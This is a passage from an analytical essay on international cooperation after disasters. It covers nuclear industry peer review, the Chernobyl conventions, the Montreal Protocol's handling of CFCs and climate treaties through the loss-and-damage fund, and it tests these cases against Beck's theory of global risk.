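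The public never sees the grade, but other chief executives hear about poor performance. According to Claims Journal (2010), they must all attend a meeting on the evaluations, where the heads of poorly performing plants explain their problems and plans. If a company still does not respond, the institute can go to the company's board and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to buy insurance, and the mutual insurer to which many members belong reads the institute's reports. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance. The presentation also says that some members challenged the institute in its first five years, after which a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

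A utility that skimps on safety can therefore lose money and reputation before any accident happens. In the Wenzhou games, fines changed people's behaviour only when the fines were nearly certain. Regular visits by other reactor operators probably come closer to that certainty than the threat of a rare disaster does.

Confidentiality makes the visits more useful because staff can admit faults without seeing them reported in the press or quoted in court. It also keeps the findings from people who live near the plant. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 of the institute's documents with the regulator's own assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports the group's conclusion that the regulator had failed to address problems the institute had raised in all eight areas of evaluation. Public Citizen was a critic of the industry,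 but it had identified a real limit to the utilities' openness, which extended only to one another.

In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91 per cent, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses to staff had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. These are the institute's own figures, and the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from peer inspection. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model that effect in 1998 and, Camacho reports, found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The institute estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so some of this cooperation paid for itself.

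The utilities also had little reason to worry about relative gains. In 1979, most of them were regional monopolies, so a safer reactor in Ohio took no customers from a company in Georgia. Parts of the electricity market have since opened to competition, and members still share safety data but keep their costs and marketing plans private. That is encouraging, but they had been sharing safety data for almost two decades before they began to compete.

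New companies are now testing how much the arrangement depends on that history. Jeff Place, an executive at the institute, argued in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create problems for the whole industry. Yet of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined the institute's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while Aalo Atomics thought it too early to commit. The institute developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many of the newcomers have yet to build anything, so staying out need not be free riding. Still, the newcomers depend on the industry's reputation as much as the older companies do, and so far that has not been enough to make most of them join.

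### From Soviet silence to two conventions

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could supply electricity until the emergency generators started. The nearest town was about a mile away. Later that day, the fires were still burning and nobody had alerted its residents or begun to evacuate them, according to IChemE, the British-based institution for chemical engineers.

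Soviet leaders did not warn foreign governments either. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet state news agency announced an accident in a few sentences. On 5 May, the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, criticised the Soviet Union for withholding information and called for a convention that would oblige governments to report such accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded in a televised speech on 14 May, accusing Western governments and media of using the accident for an anti-Soviet campaign and proposing an international early-warning system.

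The charge made in Tokyo was accurate, and the remedy proposed with it would also bind the seven countries that made the charge. It therefore looks more like pressure for a solution than blame-shifting, although all seven had reactors of their own and it suited them to keep attention on Soviet secrecy.

The two sides cooperated while they were still accusing each other. On 9 May, Soviet officials told Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that they would share information about the accident. In late August, more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov. The Soviet government had sent a 382-page analysis in advance and asked the agency not to publish it. Experts who had read it told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that it was relatively thorough and frank. Gittus (1986), a British participant, recorded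 in his notes, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, that the agency had drawn up schemes for notification and emergency help before the meeting opened.

The agency's members adopted both conventions at a special session that ended on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention took effect on 27 October, the earliest possible date, because it needed the consent of only three states. Hostile blocs had agreed on a binding rule within half a year, about as fast as one could expect under Beck's theory.

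### What a government must report

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and several other kinds of facility. A government must report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any state that may be physically affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the measures it is taking to protect people. Each member must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

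However, the government that had the accident decides whether the release is significant. The convention sets no radiation level that triggers the duty to notify and no deadline in hours. Governments must share only the data "as then available" to them and answer further questions only as far as is reasonably practicable. They "may" notify others of accidents outside the definition. The list of facilities omits nuclear weapons, so an accident with a warhead seems to fall under this voluntary clause. A state that joins can also exempt itself from arbitration and from the International Court of Justice.

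If the convention had been in force that April, the Soviet government would have owed Sweden a warning. But it could have claimed for a day or two that it did not expect the radioactivity to travel so far. The convention gives nobody the right to inspect the site and check such a claim, so Sweden would still have needed its own detectors.

Giving up secrecy after an accident is a real concession, but a smaller one than accepting limits on how a country designs and runs its reactors. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) imposes no such limits, so a government that promptly reports an explosion has met its obligations in full, even if it should never have licensed the reactor. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (1986), a state can ask others for help, and they must promptly answer whether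 they can provide it, but they are free to decline.

### Two accounts of the same explosion

After the Vienna meeting, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, had a week to write its account. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) attributes the disaster to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" combined with reactor features that amplified them. The advisers relied heavily on what the Soviet delegation had told them and warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

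They already knew about one dangerous feature of this type of reactor, known as the RBMK. Graphite sustains the chain reaction, while the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons that drive it. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so under some conditions more steam means more power, which boils more water into steam.

The Soviet delegation did not disclose that an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power. Each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core and raised the power there before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. At Chernobyl, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods before the shutdown.

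Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in 1983. The chief design engineer informed other plants with RBMK reactors and promised to correct it, but made no changes. Western analysts later identified the flaw independently when they could not reproduce the power surge the Soviet scientists had described, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, and withdrew or qualified several of the charges against the operators.

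| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| They ran all eight main pumps at once | No document forbade it, though some flow rates were too high |
| They disabled the shutdown that would follow the loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
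| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it probably made no difference |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than they seem to have realised |

INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot and starting at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, which it called most reprehensible. But it put more emphasis than INSAG-1 had on the reactor's design, and on a Soviet regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. Although INSAG-1 had credited the designers with safety improvements based on accidents such as Three Mile Island, the head of the IAEA wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident.

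The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported at the time that the Soviet delegation had named major design deficiencies as well as human error. But a Soviet commission, whose 1991 report INSAG reprinted, found that investigators in Moscow had identified some of the design defects by early June 1986 and that the papers for the Vienna meeting left them out. The omission looks like blame-shifting by a state that had approved the reactor and was now accusing its own employees. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty that night, spent four years in prison, while no designer was imprisoned. In *How it was* (1991), written after his release, he blamed the design entirely.

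Foreign experts had their own reasons to accept the Soviet account. Nuclear Engineering International describes how Western nuclear professionals stressed the differences between their reactors and the RBMK, while endorsing the Soviet emphasis on human error. Both arguments suggested that Western plants were safe. Walter Marshall, a British expert, disagreed with the second. During the Vienna meeting, he told reporters that a good design requires as little as possible of the operator and that "the designer failed", the Los Angeles Times reported. His criticism of the Soviet design still did not implicate British reactors.

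### The world association and Fukushima

In 1989, reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to exchange experience and review one another's plants. William Lee, an American utility executive who had helped found INPO, led the effort. The operators acted for the same reason the American utilities had ten years earlier. As INSAG wrote in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, "a serious accident anywhere affects the public's view of nuclear power everywhere". But WANO had no common insurer or single national regulator behind it.

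In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese officials informed the IAEA the same day, much sooner than Soviet officials had disclosed the Chernobyl accident in 1986. This is weak evidence that the notification convention worked, though, because Japan was far more open than the Soviet Union and people around the world were watching the tsunami on television.

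The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, belonged to WANO, but its peers had not persuaded it to protect the plant against a wave of that size. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant, and members later extended them to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design. The operators were right, however, that they shared a reputation. Camacho notes that the accident halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it, although American and German companies had no part in it.

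Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require upgrades to old reactors. In 2015, the treaty's members instead adopted the idea as a declaration without legal force.

### Answers to the four questions

The American utilities did see a common danger, but they feared losing their industry more than they feared radiation. In 1986, governments agreed that fallout could cross borders, but they agreed much less about where the next accident might come from, since Western experts could blame Chernobyl on Soviet reactors and management. This may be why governments settled on rules for the hours after an accident and left prevention to each country.

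Both accidents led to blame. The owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, for failing to pass on the warning from Ohio, and Babcock & Wilcox blamed the plant's operators. The lawsuit did not stop the industry from building INPO, and the exchange between Tokyo and Moscow did not stop states from agreeing to the conventions. The rival expectation better explains why the Soviet government withheld the most embarrassing information. Other countries signed the conventions without knowing about the flaw in the control rods.

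The companies accepted much more burdensome cooperation than governments did. INPO's budget was $81.6 million in 2007, and its members accept inspections that the law does not require, while governments gave up little besides some secrecy. Beck can cite the utilities' fear for their own survival as support, but the rival account also explains their success well, because the utilities were few, dealt with each other constantly and could monitor one another. They also had an insurer and a regulator, which states did not.

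There was little defensive competition. In May 1986, the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and several of its neighbours, then replaced the ban with limits on radioactivity. The ban hurt farmers in Eastern Europe, some of whose produce was probably safe, but it lasted only weeks. Neither utilities nor governments stood to gain an advantage over competitors by making their own reactors less safe, so the accidents barely tested this part of the rival expectation.

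## The ozone layer: states and chemical producers after 1985

Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) competed for customers across borders, which reactor operators rarely did. A limit on CFCs could therefore cost one country's industry more than another's, and this was a large part of why governments argued for over a decade about whether to have one. They eventually agreed on a treaty that has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

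### From spray cans to Antarctica

Manufacturers first used CFCs as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous. Later they used them mostly as propellants in spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction that does not use the chlorine up. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year, according to a 1971 estimate.

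The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, contrasts the American and European responses. Producers in the United States campaigned to discredit the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and an executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative". American consumers nevertheless cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. These changes were easy to make because few people depend on spray cans.

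The European public was fairly indifferent, and most European governments adopted only voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In 1983, the United States proposed that other countries also ban CFCs in sprays, which would have cost American companies almost nothing. European leaders rejected the idea and accused the Americans of scaremongering.

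In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchange information. Concrete obligations came only with the later Montreal Protocol (Infostart, *Fény az alagút végén*, 2026). Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. DuPont publicly backed an international freeze in 1986.

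In the negotiations that followed, the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. In Montreal in September 1987, they settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. This fits Beck's expectation that governments will act against unproven harms, because a NASA panel concluded only in 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

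### How the treaty holds its members

The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading CFCs with non-members and restricts imports of products containing CFCs from those countries. A country that stayed out to make cheap refrigerators with CFCs would lose a market each time another country joined. The restrictions also discourage companies from moving their factories to non-members, which DuPont had warned would happen unless participation was broad. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes the protocol's success partly to credible sanctions.

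Trade limits alone would have been hard on poorer countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the population were responsible for over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The 1987 text let developing countries increase their use up to a fixed level for ten years, then gave them another ten years to halve it. India and China still stayed out until the richer members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals.

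The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years. Members agreed on only $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). If that figure is right, they cut its funding by 28 per cent while its task was growing.

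The targets can change without a new treaty. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The new schedule binds all members, even those that voted against it. Adding a chemical takes an amendment that each country must ratify. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called this approach "start and strengthen", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. In 2016, members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs, by amendment. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate.

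A government that expects to miss a deadline can report itself to a committee of ten member countries. The committee works out a plan with the government and can recommend technical or financial help. The next steps are warnings and then suspension of treaty rights, which can include the right to trade in the chemicals. In 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Other countries helped pay to close its plants, and the members restricted its exports of the chemicals in the meantime. A government that can expect help has less reason to conceal a failure than the Soviet government had after Chernobyl.

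### What the United States stood to gain

The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty. The budget office was sceptical of aggressive controls, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured them. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA reached a similar conclusion. Sunstein took the EPA's estimate from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. The figures cover only the United States and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

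| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All countries carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The United States had little reason to free ride, since it stood to gain about 65 times what it would spend on cuts, even if no other country acted. An unknown threshold, which made cooperation break down in the laboratory games, mattered much less here because the American cuts would save more than they cost wherever the threshold lay.

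These numbers may be too high. They depend on a projection of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives distant deaths nearly as much weight as present ones. Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look good. His own rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, puts the benefits up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone over a longer period. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of sixty, the cuts would still have been worth making.

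In a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable and suggested that governments may act for other reasons. This is a fair reason not to treat the table as a full account of anyone's motives. Still, people who took part in the decision said the economists' study mattered, and the American position is easy to explain without solidarity.

Acting alone would not have protected Americans for long, however, because other countries' emissions would have overwhelmed the American cuts. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050 without controls, 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100, the losses would be 50, 49 and 1.2 per cent respectively. About 60 per cent of the benefit to Americans therefore depended on action by other countries. This fits Beck's realism, but it is weak evidence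 for his strong claim, because the United States had so little to sacrifice. Successive American governments did not expect cutting greenhouse gases to bring so much benefit for so little sacrifice.

### Danger, substitutes and profit

Fear of the danger clearly mattered. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and Sunstein thinks the image of a hole in a protective shield helped to mobilise people. American consumers stopped buying sprays long before a treaty was likely. But Britain was among the countries most opposed to deep cuts in 1987, even though the science was available to everyone and British scientists had discovered the Antarctic hole. ICI's exports can explain why Britain differed from countries that wanted deeper cuts, but perception of the danger can't.

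Cheap substitutes better explain the timing. US industry began to change its position in 1986, apparently because companies had made progress on safe replacements, and innovation later made the treaty cheaper than expected. However, the replacements used in refrigerators generally cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal. Companies had more reason to develop substitutes once they expected many countries to restrict CFCs at once, so the treaty itself helped keep its cost low.

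That gave producers a commercial interest in a common rule. DuPont's CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies expected to do better than foreign ones in the market for replacements. European officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes and that this explained Washington's enthusiasm. ICI later changed its mind too, as it saw the commercial opportunities in replacements. Sunstein says the reasons for DuPont's change remain unclear, and concern for its public image probably played a part.

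Public fear and commercial interest seem to have worked together. If nobody had feared skin cancer, governments would not have considered a ban, and DuPont would have had nothing to gain from one. The expected effect on each country's producers does much to explain why, once a ban looked likely, some governments wanted it soon and others wanted to wait.

### The CFC-11 emissions

By 2010, the treaty had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Its concentration in the air should have fallen at a predictable rate as sunlight slowly broke it down. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making the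 gas without reporting it.

Scientists can detect new emissions from global averages but cannot tell where they come from. That summer, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In May 2019, a group led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used wind models and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The group could not locate the rest, partly because many parts of the world have no station close enough to detect such emissions.

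Chinese officials promised zero tolerance, inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. They also disputed how much of the gas came from China. The quantities they reported finding were far too small to account for the emissions. China stayed in the treaty, and other members imposed no trade sanctions on it. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise, and a large part of the fall was in eastern China.

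Naming a culprit did not end cooperation, and the timing suggests that it helped restore compliance. The charge was unusually easy for China to accept because it rested on measurements by scientists from several countries and concerned companies that were also breaking Chinese law. The government could therefore act against them without admitting that it had cheated. China had also received money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC plants, so defending new ones would have been awkward. China might have responded differently if the government had been accused of ordering the production itself.

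The episode also showed a limit of self-reporting. China had not reported the production, and the treaty's own procedures had not uncovered it. Scientists found it because CFC-11 emissions can be detected in the air and can't be hidden, much as the Forsmark workers had detected fallout from Chernobyl.

### Recovery and its remaining problems

The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

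The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a poor guide to the long-term trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds around the Antarctic, prolonged the ozone loss. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes the scientist Paul Newman's estimate that this hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. American government researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

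Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are delaying recovery. Tighter enforcement would not solve this problem because the exemption permits these uses, so the treaty's members would have to narrow it.

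### The four questions applied to ozone

Governments slowly came to share a view of the danger, helped by joint scientific reviews that gave them the same account of its cause. By 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out of CFCs. Its doubts had faded as the evidence grew and as the British chemical producer ICI saw that it could profit from substitutes.

States and chemical producers blamed one another throughout. Europeans accused Americans of panic and of commercial motives, poorer countries blamed richer ones for creating the problem, and in 2018 China came under suspicion. The poorer countries' complaint was largely accurate, and it led to longer deadlines and the fund. Research on blame avoidance suggests we should expect denial, and there was some, but the treaty also gave both sides practical work to do.

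The cooperation was binding, and parts of it were costly. European governments accepted cuts well beyond the freeze they had wanted, and rich countries have paid into the fund for decades, long after most voters stopped thinking about ozone. Beck's account, which relies on media attention, would not have predicted that the payments would continue. They also serve the donors' interests, since uncontrolled growth in the use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would have undone the donors' own cuts.

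Defensive competition came mostly before the treaty, when European producers tried to keep their markets and avoid the cost of switching. The protocol's trade limits also hurt countries that hadn't joined, but any country could escape them by joining. After the treaty, companies competed to sell replacements for CFCs, so their rivalry helped reduce the danger.

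## Climate change: from Kyoto to the dispute over loss and damage

A few chemical companies could replace CFCs, but almost everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things made with them. Nearly all governments joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which commits its members to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and they have met almost every year since 1995 at conferences of the parties, or COPs. Greenhouse gas emissions have still grown by more than half since 1990. They were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which summarises the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

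Free riding helps explain much of why governments have been readier to join climate treaties than to cut emissions. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm worldwide. A country that would suffer a tenth of that harm saves itself only $19 by preventing a tonne, so it loses money if prevention costs $50, even though the world gains overall. Joining a treaty costs far less than making such cuts.

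### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The convention tried to share out the work through a principle called "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states have a duty to protect the climate, but rich ones should do more because they caused more of the problem and can afford more. The convention listed the industrialised countries that should cut emissions first, and made a shorter list of the richest, which also had to help pay other countries' costs. Every other member counted as a developing country. Governments have never moved Singapore, South Korea or the Gulf oil states out of that group, although several are now richer than much of Europe.

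The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, which had to emit on average about 5 per cent less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

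The senators worried about free riders and about losing factories to rivals such as China. Kyoto would also have been a bad bargain for the United States alone. Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols includes an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The benefit figure is probably too low, since later studies found more damage from warming, but even ten times that amount would have been less than the cost.

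Kyoto also had a weak penalty. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but it could avoid this by refusing a limit for that period or leaving the treaty. Canada announced its departure in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. Its environment minister said that staying would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in a 2016 review that all 36 countries that remained bound by their limits complied, although nine did so only by acquiring credits from abroad. Former communist countries met their limits easily because much of their industry had collapsed after 1990. China, which had no limit, overtook the United States as the largest annual emitter in about 2006. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. A treaty can apparently achieve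 full compliance and still do little about the danger if the countries with the most to lose from joining stay out and the fastest-growing emitters have no limits.

### Copenhagen and the arithmetic of blame

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 hoping to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected, and the conference "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it.

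Accusations followed within days. Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, wrote that China had vetoed targets for cutting emissions by 2050. Mark Lynas, a British writer who attended as an adviser to the Maldives, reported in The Guardian that Chinese negotiators had even insisted on removing rich countries' promise to cut their own emissions by 80 per cent. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that its accusers wanted to escape their obligations and set developing countries against one another.

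China's objection to rich countries' promise to cut their own emissions makes sense when that promise is combined with a global target. In an invented example, rich and developing countries each emit 20 units. If the world agrees to halve its emissions, 20 units remain. If the rich countries also promise to cut theirs by 80 per cent, they keep 4, which leaves 16 for developing countries. Together, the two targets would have required developing countries to cut emissions by a fifth while their economies were growing fast, even though neither target mentioned them.

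The charge against China was therefore accurate about who removed the targets, but it left a lot out. The United States had offered to cut its emissions by about 17 per cent from their 2005 level, which would have put them only a few per cent below their 1990 level, a smaller cut than its Kyoto target. Miliband's article shows some of the signs of blame-shifting, since he described a real obstacle but said little about the ones on his own side.

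In the accord, rich countries did promise to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks these payments, found that the promised funding first reached the target in 2022.

### What Paris left out

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced assigned cuts with pledges that each government sets for itself. Each government must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress, but the agreement does not oblige it to achieve what it pledged. The agreement kept the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added "in the light of different national circumstances", which allowed countries to stop arguing about the 1992 lists without abolishing them.

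American law strongly influenced this design. President Obama could join without a Senate vote only if the agreement created no new binding limit on emissions. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. American lawyers objected, and the conference changed the word to "should", treating "shall" as a drafting error.

The Paris Agreement dealt with compensation in a similar way. "Loss and damage" means harm from climate change that people did not or could not prevent by cutting emissions or adapting, such as a flooded village or an island made uninhabitable by the sea. In 1991, Vanuatu had proposed on behalf of small island states that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool for such losses. Article 8 of the agreement recognises loss and damage, but the accompanying decision states that the article "does not involve or provide a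 basis for any liability or compensation". When they joined, several Pacific island states declared that they were not giving up any rights under other international law.

Governments could agree in Paris because the text did not require them to settle who owed what. Leaving that question open was probably necessary to include both the United States and China, and the agreement still had some value. UNEP estimated before Paris that the world was heading for more than 3°C of warming by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the current estimates as 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges. Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year in 1990–2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. Cheap solar power accounts for part of this improvement, and it is hard to say how much of the rest governments would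 have achieved without the agreement.

### Four emitters, three rankings

The dispute over who owes what is partly about how to count emissions. The table uses rounded Global Carbon Project figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. It leaves out emissions from deforestation and other greenhouse gases.

| | Total up to 2024, billion tonnes | In 2024, billion tonnes | Per person in 2024, tonnes |
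|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 435 (1st) | 4.9 (2nd) | 14.2 (1st) |
| European Union | 300 (2nd) | 2.5 (4th) | 5.5 (3rd) |
| China | 285 (3rd) | 12.3 (1st) | 8.7 (2nd) |
| India | 65 (4th) | 3.2 (3rd) | 2.2 (4th) |

People who think polluters should pay for the damage they have done will look at the first column and blame the United States. Those who want to know where cuts would help most will look at the second and blame China, which emits more than the other three together. The last column suits those who think each person has an equal claim on the atmosphere. Americans rank first among these four, but the world's highest emissions per person are in small oil and gas producers such as Qatar, which emits around 40 tonnes per person and counts as a developing country under the 1992 convention.

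India emits more each year than the European Union, although an average Indian emits less than half as much as an average European. Preliminary data for 2025 do not change that order. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that greenhouse gas emissions fell in India and the EU and rose in China and the United States. The United States had the largest increase, 133 million tonnes.

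The starting date matters too. One might excuse nineteenth-century emissions because hardly anybody knew then that they did harm. If the count starts in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report, China has emitted about a quarter more than the United States. But the historical totals divided by today's populations are about 1,260 tonnes for each American, 670 for each EU resident, 200 for each Chinese person and 45 for each Indian. Some of China's emissions also come from making goods for Europeans and Americans.

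All these figures are accurate, and each fits a defensible idea of fairness. A government can therefore choose the measure that makes its own share look smallest without lying. American politicians who opposed Kyoto pointed to China's growing annual total, while Indian ministers usually cite historical emissions and emissions per person. Scientists can trace these emissions well, but the dispute continues because governments disagree about which of them should count. Beck, by contrast, expected blame to be arbitrary because he thought the causes of global risks were impossible to trace.

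### Money for damage that has already happened

Developing countries won a loss-and-damage fund at COP27 in 2022, and governments put it into operation at COP28 a year later. The first pledges totaled $661 million. The United Arab Emirates, which counts as a developing country under the 1992 lists, promised $100 million, as much as Germany. But contributions are voluntary, and new pledges over the next two years came to only about $144 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

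Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reports that 27 contributors had pledged $822 million to the fund and paid $448 million of it by mid-2026. In a letter described in the article, 200 organisations put the need at $400 billion a year. That figure covers far more than the fund's current work, so governments' actual requests are a better comparison. When the fund invited its first applications, 119 countries submitted 176 requests for about $2.8 billion, according to FRLD (2026), a statement from the fund. The board raised the money available for this start-up phase from $250 million to $342 million, about 12 per cent of the amount requested, and postponed its funding decisions until December 2026.

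Philstar's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that the fund had still not disbursed any money by November 2026. The fund had set aside $20 million for Nepal following floods there in August, but only after a special request and an extraordinary board meeting. Carbon Brief calculated that this sum would cover 0.7 per cent of the floods' cost.

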